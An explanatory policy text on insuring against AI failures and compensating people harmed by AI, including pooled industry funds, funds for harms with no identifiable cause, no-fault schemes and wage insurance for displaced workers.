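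AI is harder to insure than cars because many failures can happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, claims average $10 million a year and almost never exceed $20 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is the same, but the insurer faces $1 billion in claims about once a century. Some insurers may prefer to avoid this risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from business liability policies.

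The nuclear industry pools its largest risks. US law requires the operators of large reactors to buy $500 million of private insurance per site. If the damage from an accident exceeds that amount, every operator has to contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives operators a financial reason to care about each other's safety, and the few developers of frontier models could have a similar arrangement. But the law also caps the nuclear industry's liability, so victims of an even larger accident would depend on Congress for further compensation.

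A fund can also pay when nobody knows who caused the harm. In Britain, motor insurers finance a body that compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A similar fund for AI could compensate people who lose their savings to a voice-cloning scam, even if the police never identify the caller or the model. It would be less fair to the companies that finance it, since a careful provider of hosted models would help pay for harm from open-weight models it had nothing to do with.

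A compensation fund can avoid long arguments about causation by listing the injuries it covers. The US vaccine injury programme, which began in 1988, presumes that a vaccine caused certain injuries if they appear within a set time. A tax on vaccines funds the programme, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. An AI fund could pay every patient who received a wrong diagnosis from a recalled tool. But a flat tax does little to encourage safety, so companies with worse safety records should pay more.

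### Support for displaced workers

People who lose work to AI usually have nobody to sue, because employers can lawfully automate tasks. Bernardi and colleagues note that compensation could in principle exceed a worker's old salary. Few existing programmes pay close to that much. In a study of experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the early 1980s, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found long-term earnings losses of about 25% a year. At that rate, a person who earned $60,000 a year would lose about $150,000 over ten years.

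Retraining can help, but people have to choose a new occupation before they know whether AI will change that one too. Wage insurance avoids this problem by paying people part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. A US programme for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade covered half the gap for up to two years, up to $10,000 in total. Someone whose salary fell from $45,000 to $35,000 could receive $5,000 a year, reaching the limit after two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in 2024 that eligible workers were more likely to find work quickly and earned more in total over the following years.

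That programme required evidence that trade had contributed to the job losses. Officials would struggle to apply the same test to AI, particularly if companies mostly cut back on hiring, as some of the early evidence suggests. A 22-year-old who never gets a first job as a programmer has no lost wage to insure and can't show which company would have hired them. Subsidies for hiring and training young people would help them more. Governments could also support everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason. This would cost more than supporting only people displaced by AI, but officials would not have to decide whether AI or a recession had ended a particular job.
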